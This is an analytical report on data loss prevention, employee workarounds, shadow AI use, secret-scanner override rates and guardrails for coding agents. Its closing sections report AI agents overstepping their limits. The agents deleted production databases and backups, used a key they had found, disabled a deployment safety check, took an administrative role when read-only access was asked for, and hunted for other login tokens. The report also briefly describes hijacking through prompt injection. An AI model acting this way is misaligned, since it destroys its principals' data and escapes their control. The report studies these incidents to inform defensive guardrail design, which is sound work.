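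The survey is better evidence for the weaker claim that DLP often detects a loss after it has happened. The FDIC's eight cases fit that pattern. This may be partly due to how companies set up the software. The Cloud Security Alliance found uneven enforcement across channels, as well as the business pressure already mentioned. An administrator who expects complaints about blocked emails may set DLP to log suspicious emails instead of blocking them, so it can recognise a leak without stopping it. The 16% figure doesn't separate leaks that the software missed from leaks that it recorded and let through, and those two problems need different fixes.

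### Where the 30% estimate comes from

Microsoft advertises a much more encouraging number, saying that Purview, its data security and compliance product, "delivered 30% reduction in data breach likelihood". The figure comes from a 2025 study that Microsoft commissioned from Forrester Consulting, and it describes a hypothetical "composite" organisation. Forrester created the composite by combining answers from customer interviews, and used it to estimate the return on buying Purview.

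This composite has a 70% chance each year of a breach that could cost more than $3.3 million. Reducing that chance by 30% should save about $690,000 a year (0.7 × $3.3 million × 0.3), but Microsoft reports a saving of just over $225,000. Forrester may have applied the 30% to only some kinds of breach, or discounted the result for caution, but the percentage evidently doesn't apply simply to the whole risk.

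A later Forrester study of Microsoft's whole range of security products, including Purview, shows where such a percentage comes from. Microsoft commissioned this study too, and it was published in 2026. Forrester interviewed 11 decision-makers and surveyed 362 customers, all of whom had experience with the products. It then assumed that a company with 10,000 employees has $2.25 million a year of risk that the products can address, and that the products reduce the likelihood of a breach by 15% in the first year, 25% in the second and 30% in the third. Forrester gives the source of those percentages as "Interviews and survey". One interviewee, a regional security chief at an engineering firm, estimated that Purview had reduced insider risk by 30%, and another, at a hospitality company, estimated 25%.

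Forrester took 20% off the resulting savings to allow for uncertainty. Applying the same reduction and three-year build-up to the Purview study would give an average saving of about $430,000 a year, still nearly twice what Microsoft reported.

It is also odd that the whole range of products reduces breaches by "up to 30%" when Purview alone had supposedly reduced them by 30% a year earlier. The whole range includes protection against malware and stolen logins, which should prevent some breaches that Purview can't. The two composites faced different risks, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but their similarity makes more sense if satisfied customers tend to say about 30% when asked for an estimate.

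Even an honest and careful customer can learn very little about a product from a year with a breach followed by a year without one. If a company has a 70% chance of a breach each year and its security doesn't change, there is a 21% chance of that sequence (0.7 × 0.3, if the years are independent). If the company bought a product after the first year that cut the risk by 30%, to 49%, the chance would rise only to about 36%. In the Forrester survey, 58% of respondents said they had experienced fewer breaches, but Forrester did not compare them with similar companies that hadn't bought the products.

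Following about 85 companies with the product and 85 similar ones without it for a year would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 49%, by the usual statistical standards.

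## Why do employees work around controls or use unapproved tools?

Blocking an email prevents a leak only if the sender doesn't then get the data out another way. Doing so would be circumvention, which means getting work done by a route that avoids a control, with or without bad intent. Most research on circumvention describes employees who know that security matters but have a job to finish. It is harder to establish how many employees circumvent controls, though for AI tools there are now logs as well as surveys.

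### How much effort people will accept

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort a rule required against the benefits they saw for themselves and the company. They complied up to a point, then complied less. The researchers call this limited willingness the compliance budget, and argue that security managers should manage it as carefully as a financial budget.

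If employees will put only a limited amount of effort into complying with security controls, a company can't judge a new control in isolation. A DLP warning that takes 20 seconds to dismiss is trivial by itself, but it may be the employee's fifteenth interruption of the day. A false warning uses up some of that effort without protecting any data. The evidence comes from seventeen interviews, which are enough to suggest that such a limit exists but not to measure it.

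A larger interview study found that some employees adopt their own practices when security rules get in the way of their work. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees at one multinational. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 53 said that security mechanisms had blocked their main task, and 43 said they had responded with practices the company didn't prescribe. 38 had found their own solutions because IT support was slow. One employee described a new team member who got access to the team's systems about four months late, shortly before leaving.

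Kirlappos and colleagues call these homemade practices "shadow security", because the employees were still trying to be careful. Someone might break the rule about where to store a file, for example, but delete the copy afterwards. But employees may not know which precautions matter, and neither may their managers. In the study, 57 employees said they picked up security rules from their manager or colleagues, and the three managers who took part said they had received no security training.

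The 43 employees are 36% of the sample, but this figure isn't a reliable rate of circumvention. They volunteered through a company newsletter, and the interviewers asked about policies in general without pressing anyone to confess, so others may have kept quiet about circumventing controls.

Hospitals are a more extreme case. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed or observed hundreds of medical workers. They concluded that workarounds were the norm and that staff often taught them to each other as correct practice. One physician, whose dictation system timed out after five minutes, estimated spending almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging back in. At a large city hospital, death certificates required a doctor's digital thumbprint, but the scanner could read only one doctor's thumbs.

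Koppel and colleagues don't give a rate, so their claim that workarounds are "the norm" is an impression from fieldwork. Clinicians also have a stronger reason than most employees to work around controls, because a delay can hurt a patient, while a developer who waits for permission usually just finishes late.

### Ignorance, convenience, deadlines and malice

Suppose a payroll clerk sends salary data outside the company by an unapproved route. If the clerk doesn't know the rule, a short explanation would probably fix it. If the clerk knows the rule but the approved route takes ten minutes longer, more training won't help much, and the company needs to make the approved route faster. If DLP blocked the file at 4:40 and the accountant needs it by 5:00, the clerk needs somebody who can release it within minutes. And if the clerk is selling the data, the company needs to tighten access and investigate.

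The log could look the same in all four cases, so the company would have to ask the clerk, or at least find out what the clerk was working on. Kirlappos and colleagues say security staff tend to assume ignorance and respond with education campaigns. They are sometimes right, since 62 of the study's interviewees said the company didn't communicate adequately about security. But training also takes time, and employees who already find a rule unworkable may resent being told about it again.

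The hospital's emailed warnings worked on snooping staff, who lost nothing by stopping. A similar warning would probably work less well on a clerk who has to get a file to an accountant, because stopping would interfere with the clerk's work.

Malice is also hard to separate from convenience in practice. Kiteworks, a security vendor, attributes 60% of the malicious-insider breaches in the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 breach data to convenience. If so, many of these insiders knowingly broke a rule to save effort, and a company that treated them all as thieves would investigate people who mainly needed a better tool.

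### How many employees use unapproved AI tools

Shadow IT is software or services that employees use for work without approval, and shadow AI is AI tools used the same way. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. People who hide their AI use from a manager may also hide it from a survey, so logs are more useful than surveys here.

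The largest set of logs comes from Netskope, whose software monitors what employees do online. SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026) reports that the data covers millions of users between October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, the share of workplace AI users who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47%.

This looks like a large improvement, but the number of people using these apps roughly tripled in the same period. For every 100 AI users at the start, 78 used personal accounts. A year later there would be 300 AI users, of whom 141 used personal accounts. So the number of people using personal accounts probably rose by about 80%, even though their share fell. (Netskope may have averaged the two figures across companies in different ways, so this is rough.)

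Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) also gives a figure of 47%, but this is the share of workplace AI conversations that took place under a personal identity. It comes from the logs of LayerX, a security company that Akamai recently bought. Of the conversations under a corporate email address, 14% used a personal subscription instead of the company's licence. In total, about 55% of conversations took place outside a company licence. A few heavy users account for many of the conversations, so the share of employees working outside a company licence could be quite different. Akamai gives no sample size, and like Netskope it sells products to control this kind of use.

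Some published figures for shadow AI also count approved use. In Verizon's annual breach report, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), 45% is the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". But the press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%. The report also says that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts. If that 67% applies to the regular users, about 30% of employees are regular users with a non-corporate account.

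### What happens when a company supplies an approved tool

Netskope's logs also cover employer-managed accounts. Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* gives similar figures for Europe. The last row of this table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Share of AI users | Worldwide, before | Worldwide, after | Europe, before | Europe, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
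| Use a personal account | 78% | 47% | 79% | 43% |
| Use a managed account | 25% | 62% | 28% | 72% |
| Use both | 4% | 9% | 7% | 15% |
| Managed-account users who also use a personal one | 16% | 15% | 25% | 21% |

The number of people who use both managed and personal accounts seems to have grown mostly because more people had a managed account. The number of people with managed accounts grew about as fast, and the share of them who also used a personal account barely changed worldwide and fell slightly in Europe. Netskope instead interprets the growth in people using both as a sign that managed accounts still lack the convenience or features people want, and Digiworld interprets it as a sign that shadow AI is changing form rather than disappearing.

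Roughly 85% of people with a managed account worldwide did not use a personal one where Netskope could see it. This is decent evidence that most employees will use an approved tool if they have one. It isn't proof, because a company that buys managed accounts may also start blocking personal ones, and the published figures don't separate the two explanations. Netskope's customers also pay for monitoring, so they may be stricter than other companies.

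### Developers and unapproved agents

Developers seem to follow the same pattern. Chatterjee's *Shadow AI is already writing your code* reports a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 52% of developers who used ChatGPT did so through a personal account, compared with 17% for GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q Developer, which companies more often buy centrally. The figure was 35% across the ten most popular tools, though Chatterjee describes this both as a share of developers and as a share of usage.

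According to Sonar's *State of Code report series*, all 1,149 respondents had used AI at work in the past year, and some were self-employed. Self-employed developers have no employer's rules to break and may have only a personal account. The 35% figure therefore probably overstates the problem among employees who use AI. It covers chatbots and code completion as well as agents.

Scans of developers' machines come closer to measuring agents. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 43% of developers ran at least two AI coding tools and 37% ran at least three. About half (50.8%) had installed an MCP server, a program that connects an agent to an outside tool or data source. One in seven of these developers had at least one security finding in their setup. Snyk sells a product for managing these risks, and its sample included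 early adopters of that product, who may use more AI tools than most developers.

Snyk didn't report whether employers had approved any of these tools, so a developer with three coding tools may have approval for all three. Akamai's figures on browser extensions don't show approval either. In companies with over 2,500 employees, 9.5% of users had an AI extension, compared with 17.7% in companies with 1,000 to 2,500. Nearly three quarters of these extensions requested high or critical permissions, but the figures don't show how many had been through a security review.

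Nobody seems to have surveyed how many organisations can list the coding agents their developers use. Canale and Soulis cite a Snyk finding that roughly a third of an organisation's AI footprint is visible to its security program, but the finding comes from customers who were using Snyk to look for AI they didn't know about. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) describes a larger study, in which 1,004 of 3,044 customer accounts had an agent framework, an MCP server or both. Snyk mostly scanned code repositories, so the figure counts companies that build or configure agents. It doesn't include agents that developers only installed on their laptops, and it doesn't show how much of this security teams already knew about.

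A complete list of agents is hard to produce even with software built to find them. Canale and Soulis wrote a detector for Windows laptops and tested it on 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary programs. It found every agent in most runs. Two simpler rules, which looked only for programs that connect to the internet and run commands, also flagged every ordinary program they had built to behave like an agent. Developers use many such programs, so a company relying on those rules would have the same trouble with false alarms as it has with DLP.

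The detector caught an agent that ran only occasionally in about one scan in three. That may be good enough for an inventory, because hourly scans, if independent, would have a 96% chance of catching such an agent at least once in an eight-hour day. But the researchers ran the whole test on one computer, and the detector would probably catch a smaller share of agents at a company with thousands of different setups.

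### Which agents a policy reaches

Even after a company knows which agents it has, its policy controls only the software that reads it. GitHub says of its managed settings that "any client that sits outside your policy is a gap". GitHub can close such gaps in its own products, but not in another company's.

If a company's developers resemble those in Snyk's scan, settings that apply to only one product leave at least 43% of developers with another tool that the settings don't cover. The company could write separate settings for each product, but then somebody has to keep them consistent.

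Some vendors sell a single layer of rules for several agents. Endor Labs offers one that works through hooks, which are small programs that run when an agent is about to act. According to its documentation, the product enforces policies on supported agents but only detects other AI coding tools. If a hook can't run, the agent's action goes ahead, and the event is missing from the inventory and the list of violations until someone fixes the cause. In one agent that Endor Labs lists, managed settings never load, so the hooks don't run and the administrator gets no warning.

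Letting the action go ahead when a hook fails is reasonable, since developers would be furious if a broken hook stopped all their work. But then an empty list of violations could mean either that the agents followed the rules or that nothing was checking them. So an administrator also needs to know how many agents are running and how many of those are reporting.

Endor Labs also says its product targets accidental behaviour by agents and won't stop a person who deliberately tries to defeat the controls. The tax agency's tests showed that DLP has the same weakness.

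### Does blocking drive use out of sight?

Canale and Soulis designed their detector to inform users instead of blocking agents, partly because "blocking without visibility only pushes usage to less visible channels". They didn't measure this effect. They also cite a model in which prohibiting employees' own AI tools leaves about as much risk as doing very little, though that result depends on the model's assumptions. In what is probably the best-known ban, Samsung prohibited generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. No one seems to have published a before-and-after measurement of employees' behavior at Samsung or any other company with a full ban.

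Netskope takes the opposite view, reporting that 90% of organisations block at least one AI app and that these blocks have "generally been very effective". It points out that the number of AI apps it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. This is weak evidence, because use in Akamai's data falls to nearly zero by the 30th most popular app, so most of the new apps would have had few users even without blocking. Netskope also can't see what blocked employees do on their personal phones.

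Kirlappos and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that hard technical controls may prevent workarounds, but warn that such controls make employees resentful, and that resentful employees resist later controls too.

The disagreement comes down to two quantities. Suppose 100 developers use an unapproved agent that the company can see, and the company blocks it. A fraction $d$ of them carry on where the company can't see, and the rest stop or switch to an approved tool. If a hidden user causes $k$ times as much harm as a visible one, and the approved tool's own risks are small, blocking reduces harm when

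$$d < \frac{1}{k}$$

If hidden use is twice as harmful as visible use, blocking a tool helps as long as fewer than half the developers keep using it. Nobody has published a good estimate of either number for coding agents. The closest figure for $d$, the share who keep using the tool, is the 15% of managed-account users who also used a personal account. If $d$ were that low, hidden use would have to be nearly seven times as harmful before blocking did more harm than good. But that figure covers only personal accounts Netskope could see, and people who keep using a tool after a block may differ from those users.

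Without an approved tool, $d$ is probably much higher, because the developers still have the same work to do. So combining firm blocking with a good approved tool seems like the better choice, although the evidence for supplying the tool is much stronger than the evidence for blocking.

The approved tool has to meet developers' needs. Sonar found that development teams use four AI tools on average, for different tasks, so one approved agent may not replace everything a company blocks. If the approved agent's guardrails constantly interrupt developers or refuse ordinary commands, some developers will turn the prompts off where they can, and others will go back to an agent with no guardrails.

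## How have developers responded to tools that block secrets in code?

Developers have worked for years with one form of DLP, the secret scanner, which checks code for secrets (passwords, access keys and other credentials) and warns about them or blocks them from entering a shared repository. Secret scanners are probably the closest precedent for coding-agent guardrails, because they interrupt the same developers who now run coding agents, often at `git push`, a command the agents also run. Developers can usually override a warning, and researchers counted how often they did so at one large company.

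### What happens when a scanner finds a secret

Suppose a developer pastes a database password into a settings file to get a test working and forgets to take it out. GitHub's push protection scans the new code before accepting it. If it finds the password, it rejects the push and shows the developer what kind of secret it found, where it is and how to fix the problem. The developer then has to remove the password from the commit history, the saved sequence of changes. Deleting it in a later change isn't enough, because anyone with the repository can still read the earlier version.

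A developer can override the block by giving a reason, such as that the password is only for testing or that the scanner is wrong. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) also permits an override in an emergency, so that a developer can fix an outage before dealing with the secret. According to Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection*, the override doesn't dismiss the alert, so the security team can still see it.

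Scanners also search code that people have already shared. Deleting a password from that code doesn't help much, since other people may have copies. Somebody has to revoke the password and give a new one to every system that used it.

### A company where developers overrode half the warnings

*Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) studied an anonymous US software company with more than a thousand full-time developers. The company's own scanner checked nearly every push. Between June 2019 and May 2020, developers made 18 million pushes to 75,000 repositories and received about 142,000 warnings, fewer than one per hundred pushes.

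| What the developer did | Warnings | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed the flagged text | 37,000 | 26% |
| Dropped the file or abandoned the work | 32,000 | 22% |
| Overrode the warning once | 63,000 | 44% |
| Overrode it permanently | 10,000 | 7% |

Developers overrode 51% of the warnings. The researchers didn't check which warnings were about real secrets, so the share of leaks that the scanner prevented is unknown. Some developers presumably responded to the other 49% by rewriting or abandoning harmless code.

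Removing the flagged text was often hard. Developers needed an average of 6.6 pushes to do it, though a few cases with hundreds of attempts raise that average. Developers who overrode a warning one time had made an average of 2.6 pushes, so many of them may have tried to fix the problem before giving up.

The researchers sent an anonymous survey to 451 developers who had overridden a warning in the previous week, asking why and including a link to the flagged code. A quarter of them replied.

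| Answer | Developers |
|---|---:|
| It wasn't a credential | 50 |
| It was already in the code before my change | 7 |
| It was real, and we have removed it | 16 |
| It was real, and we intend to remove it | 9 |
| It was real, and we won't remove it | 16 |
| Something else | 15 |

Rahman and colleagues count the first two rows, 50% of the overrides, as false positives. They also attributed 11 of the 15 "something else" answers to the tool and four to the developer's circumstances. With these included, about 60% of the overrides were due to the tool. The other 40% usually involved a real secret that the developer pushed anyway.

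If the survey is representative, about a fifth of all warnings (40% of 51%) ended with a real secret in the repository, at least for a while. About 7% ended with a real secret that the developer planned to leave there. The company had further scans to catch such secrets and required teams to replace any they exposed.

The true share of real secrets may be higher, because the developers were judging their own decisions. Two of the 50 who said the flagged text wasn't a credential then described a real credential for a test system. The seven who blamed older code may also have been warned about real secrets that somebody else had put there. Such a warning is a nuisance to the developer, but any real secret is still exposed.

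Of the 16 who planned to leave a real secret in place, eight said it wasn't for a production system and six said it protected nothing of much value. Among the nine who intended to remove theirs later, four weren't sure what to use instead, three had a deadline at risk, three had tried but found it too difficult in the time available, and two said removing it would break another team's services. Developers could choose several answers. These numbers are small, but they fit the interviews with other employees, who mostly circumvented controls to get work done.

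Better pattern matching wouldn't have helped, as with the payroll clerk's permitted email, because a scanner can't tell whether a password protects customer records or made-up test data. The developer often knows, but Rahman and colleagues warn that developers underestimate the risk, since an attacker can use a low-value credential to reach something more valuable.

The overrides were also concentrated. Among developers who received at least one warning, 20% were responsible for 85% of the potential secrets that got through. These developers may have been careless, or they may have worked on code that constantly sets off the scanner.

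### Why scanners misfire and miss

The company's scanner wasn't unusually bad. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues) tested nine scanners on 818 public repositories containing 4,457 distinct secrets. The repositories came from SecretBench, a benchmark that Basak and other researchers had built earlier by manually labelling possible secrets.

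| Scanner | Alerts | False alerts | Distinct secrets missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 25% | 64% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 54% | 12% |
| "Commercial X" | 86,607 | 75% | 52% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 81% | 54% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 94% | 48% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 95% | 79% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 98% | 83% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 99% | 62% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 99.7% | 33% |

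Basak's 2025 dissertation, *Towards Risk-based Secret Management in Software Artifacts*, summarises these results as 25% to 99% of alerts being false and 14% to 99% of secrets being missed. The range for missed secrets comes from a stricter count than the table's, in which a scanner has to find every copy of a secret in exactly the right place. The table counts a secret as found if the scanner detects it at least once anywhere in the repository, since one detection is enough for a company to know it should revoke the secret. On that count, the scanners missed 12% to 83% of secrets.

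False alerts mostly came from rules that were too general. One rule treated anything ending in "key" or "token" as a secret, so it flagged "testkey" and "sampletoken". Scanners also look for strings that seem random by measuring their entropy, but this can be misleading. TruffleHog scored "ThisIsAReallyLongString" slightly higher than a string of jumbled letters and digits.

Scanners missed some secrets because of attempts to avoid false alerts. For example, ggshield skipped HTML files, though HTML was among the five file types with the most real secrets. *Secrets Story*, published by Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, also reports that filters meant to reduce noise make scanners miss working keys for many popular services. Scanners missed other secrets because rules were badly written or vendors hadn't added rules for new kinds of key.

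The benchmark's creators found the candidate secrets with Gitleaks and TruffleHog, which gave those two scanners an advantage, so Gitleaks' 12% probably overstates how well it performs. The researchers also counted real secrets that weren't in the benchmark as false positives, so some scanners may be more precise than their results suggest.

A scanner can eliminate many false alerts by testing whether each key works. When the researchers set TruffleHog to report only keys it had verified, its precision rose from 6% to 90%, but its alerts fell from about 91,000 to 611, which means it reported about 550 real secrets instead of 5,400. Many of the others had probably stopped working, so it was reasonable to ignore them. But a scanner can verify a key only if the service that issued it offers a way to check it, and GitGuardian (2026), which sells secret scanning, says about 46% of critical secrets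 have no such check.

### GitHub's choice to block only what it can recognise

GitHub limited what push protection could block because a false alert can hold up a push. At launch it covered 69 patterns that the company considered highly reliable (GitHub, 2022). GitHub had also changed the format of its own keys to make them easier to recognise, and was working with other issuers on theirs. Most DLP administrators can't do this because they don't control the format of the data they protect, such as Social Security numbers.

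The drawback is that the scanner misses secrets without a distinctive format, such as ordinary passwords. In the nine-scanner comparison, it found 1,606 distinct secrets, while Gitleaks found 3,901. GitHub cites its 75% precision in that comparison and says "it's not that GitHub is finding fewer secrets", which the counts contradict. Favoring precision may still be the better choice for a tool that blocks pushes.

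GitHub's published figures on blocking are mostly counts. Push protection prevented 17,000 potential leaks in its first year, and has blocked millions of secrets since GitHub turned it on by default for public repositories in 2024. In 2025 GitHub said it was blocking several secrets a minute. GitHub also counted more than 39 million leaked secrets in 2024, or about 74 a minute, so push protection probably stops a small share of leaks. The comparison is rough, because the 39 million may include old secrets and kinds that push protection doesn't block.

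GitHub doesn't seem to have published how often developers override its blocks, but each customer organisation can see how many secrets were blocked and how many of those blocks its developers overrode (*Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations*, 2023). A company planning guardrails for coding agents may therefore already have data on how its developers respond to being blocked.

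In 2026, GitHub used language models to improve its detection of passwords and other secrets with no fixed format. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a check, developed with Microsoft, that examines how the code uses a suspicious string. A string passed to a database login is more likely to be a real password than one that only appears in a list of identifiers. When GitHub tested the check on alerts that customers had confirmed were false, the check removed 76% of them.

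Every alert in that test was false, so a check that rejected everything would have scored 100%. GitHub says detection remained strong, but doesn't say how many real secrets the check rejected. Suppose a queue has 100 alerts, half of them real. Removing 76% of the false ones raises precision from 50% to 81%. If the check also rejects a tenth of the real ones, precision is still 79%, but five real secrets no longer produce an alert.

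In October 2026 GitHub introduced a model built to detect secrets. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub’s model for secret detection*, report that it reduced the median scan time by 86%, which matters when a developer is waiting for a push to finish. They also report an 11.5% rise in "weighted acceptance", apparently a measure of how often users treat an alert as real. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) describes the use of this kind of detection in push protection, which lets GitHub block secrets that have no recognisable format. This should prevent more leaks, but it means GitHub no longer blocks only what a simple pattern can identify reliably. How often developers override the new blocks would be a good indication of whether they trust them as much as the old ones.

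### How long leaked keys keep working

When a scanner misses a secret or a developer overrides the warning, the damage depends on how quickly someone revokes the key. Basak and colleagues cite research in which attackers began using leaked keys within about a minute.

Owners are usually slow to revoke exposed secrets. In 2024, GitGuardian found that 90% of exposed secrets still worked at least five days after it had notified the developer, according to ReversingLabs. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of a set of keys that worked when the company found them in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026.

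That means owners revoked fewer than one in ten of the remaining keys in a year. At that pace, half the keys that worked in January 2026 would still work in 2033. Some probably belong to abandoned hobby projects and protect nothing, so companies may revoke their important keys faster. GitGuardian benefits from this finding because it sells help with revoking keys, but the basic finding is easy to believe. Revoking a key can break whatever still uses it, and often nobody knows what that is.

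GitHub had the same difficulty with its own code. Several years ago, its scanner raised more than 20,000 alerts across 15,000 repositories. Five repositories accounted for about 18,000 of them, and every secret in those five was inactive, mostly because GitHub uses realistic fake secrets to test its scanner. Staff closed those alerts within days. The remaining 2,000 or so took most of nine months, partly because they had to find out who owned each key and could safely replace it.

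Before working through the backlog, GitHub turned on push protection everywhere and didn't let teams opt out, so that new secrets wouldn't replace the ones it had fixed. It later made secret removal one of the standards it used to measure engineering teams. GitHub wants to advertise its product, but its account is still useful evidence that a company can clear a large backlog if it gives each alert an owner.

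### Do coding agents leak more secrets?

GitGuardian found about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. Of the commits that named Claude Code as a co-author, 3.2% leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

This doesn't show that Claude Code is more likely than a person to leak secrets when writing the same code. If its commits are about twice as long as average, the leak rate per line could be the same. Its users may also differ, since GitGuardian notes that AI has brought in people who build apps without being developers, and they may never have learned to keep passwords out of code. Some of the flagged secrets may be convincing fakes that an agent wrote for a test. GitGuardian's scanner gave many false alerts in the nine-scanner comparison,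 although its public monitoring may use different settings.

The rate of secrets per commit matters to a company whatever the cause. If developers with agents make twice as many commits, and each is twice as likely to contain a secret, the company has four times as many secrets to catch. A larger share of the scanner's warnings should be correct, though, because a larger share of commits contain secrets.

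GitHub has also started to scan earlier. *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March* (2026) describes an option to run its secret scanning inside coding agents, so that an agent can check code before committing it. This could make secrets much easier to remove, since any caught at that point would never enter the commit history. But there don't yet seem to be published figures on how many secrets this scanning catches.

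### When developers act on a warning

Google and Facebook had already learned about warnings from tools that look for bugs in code. Facebook's experience with its bug finder, Infer, shows how much timing matters. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that Facebook first ran Infer overnight and assigned developers 20 to 30 of the bugs it found. The developers fixed almost none of them. When Facebook ran the same analysis as developers submitted changes for review, developers fixed over 70% of the bugs it reported. The first batch was small and this wasn't a controlled trial, but the difference is large. A developer who has just written the code still remembers how it works and is clearly the person who should fix it.

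*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning after which the developer takes no positive action, even if the warning was technically correct. Tricorder, Google's system for showing warnings during code review, allows up to 10% of a check's warnings to be effective false positives. If developers mark a check's warnings as "not useful" more often than that, Google can switch the check off until its author improves it. Google's standard for checks that stop code from compiling is no effective false positives.

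The scanner that Rahman and colleagues studied did badly by Google's definition. About 40% of its warnings led to no useful action, even if we count as successes every abandoned push and every developer who removed the secret later or intended to. That is four times the rate Google tolerates for code review comments, which are less disruptive than this scanner's blocked pushes.

The scanner warned developers when they pushed code, which was reasonably good timing, but by then the secret was already in their local commit history. Some developers also didn't know where else to put the secret. Seven developers asked for a way to silence a particular warning permanently, a feature the scanner already had. Rahman and colleagues recommend giving better instructions and scanning earlier, ideally while the developer is still writing. They also recommend a second check on overrides, so that a developer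 with an outage to fix can push the code without the secret being forgotten.

A warning might also get more attention if it explained what the secret protects. In a survey of 52 developers for Basak's dissertation, 86% prioritized removing the secrets with the highest risk scores. They might not do the same in practice, but the developers who left real secrets in place were also judging risk, and they had no score to help them catch their mistakes.

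Google's two standards also seem sensible for coding agents. A guardrail can be wrong one time in ten if it only adds a comment for the developer to read, but one that stops the agent needs to be right nearly every time or offer a quick override that somebody later reviews.

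## How do coding agents differ from the employees DLP was built to watch?

The evidence on false alarms, warnings and workarounds comes from people such as payroll clerks, departing FDIC staff and developers with a deadline. A coding agent may use a developer's login and run the same commands, but it works much faster, makes some different mistakes and has no job to lose. Most of these differences make guardrails harder to get right. But a guardrail usually has more information than a DLP system, and a mistaken block can do much less harm.

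### What coding agents have done wrong

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses examples from the log to explain auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether Claude Code's commands may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. The right-hand column below is an inference from how content inspection works, not Anthropic's assessment.

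| What the agent did or tried to do | Could content inspection have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Deleted branches (separate lines of work) on a shared server after a vague request | No |
| Uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster | Probably, because the token has a recognisable format |
| Tried to restructure a production database | No |
| Searched through settings files for other login tokens after a login error | Possibly, when the agent read the files |
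| Tried to cancel a job because its name resembled the user's | No |
| Tried to share a script through an outside website | Only if the script matched a rule |
| Retried a failed deployment with the safety check turned off | No |
| Tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site | Only if the report matched a rule |
| Tried to kill processes across about 2,000 parts of a cluster | No |
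| Chose a role with full administrative control when asked for read-only billing access | No |

Content inspection could not have caught six of the ten cases, because the harm did not involve sensitive data. Anthropic chose these examples to show what its classifier is for, so leaks may make up a larger share of the full log.

Other companies have had worse outcomes. In July 2025 the coding agent of Replit, which hosts software projects, deleted a production database (the live one a business runs on). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. Content inspection wouldn't have prevented it, because deleting a database doesn't send its contents anywhere.

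In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and reports that the agent used an access key it had found in the code. The agent also deleted the backups.

Content inspection couldn't have recognised that deletion, but it might have stopped the agent earlier by checking tool results and flagging the key before the model received it. That check would also have interrupted PocketOS's work every time an agent opened a file with a key in it, which happens often in many companies' code.

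In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data. Content inspection would not have caught the mistake, because the same command would have been fine on the test database.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 known cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That count doesn't show how common such incidents are, and Cyera sells both DLP and a product for guarding agents.

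### Why agents take harmful actions

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. An attacker can hijack it through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. The model may also be misaligned, which Anthropic says typically means that it pursues a goal of its own.

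The PocketOS agent seems to have been overeager, at least in using a key that nobody had given it for the task. The Opus 5 deletion was an honest mistake. The loss of 48,000 files reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* was apparently one too. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so deleting what seems to be a copy can delete the original. The Replit case is harder to classify, because excessive access explains why the agent could delete the database but not why it did.

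Careless or hurried employees do similar things, and DLP handles their mistakes fairly well when the mistake is a leak. A misaligned agent would differ more from those employees. When Anthropic described auto mode, it wrote that it wasn't seeing misalignment in practice, but it has since used the word for four incidents during cybersecurity tests.

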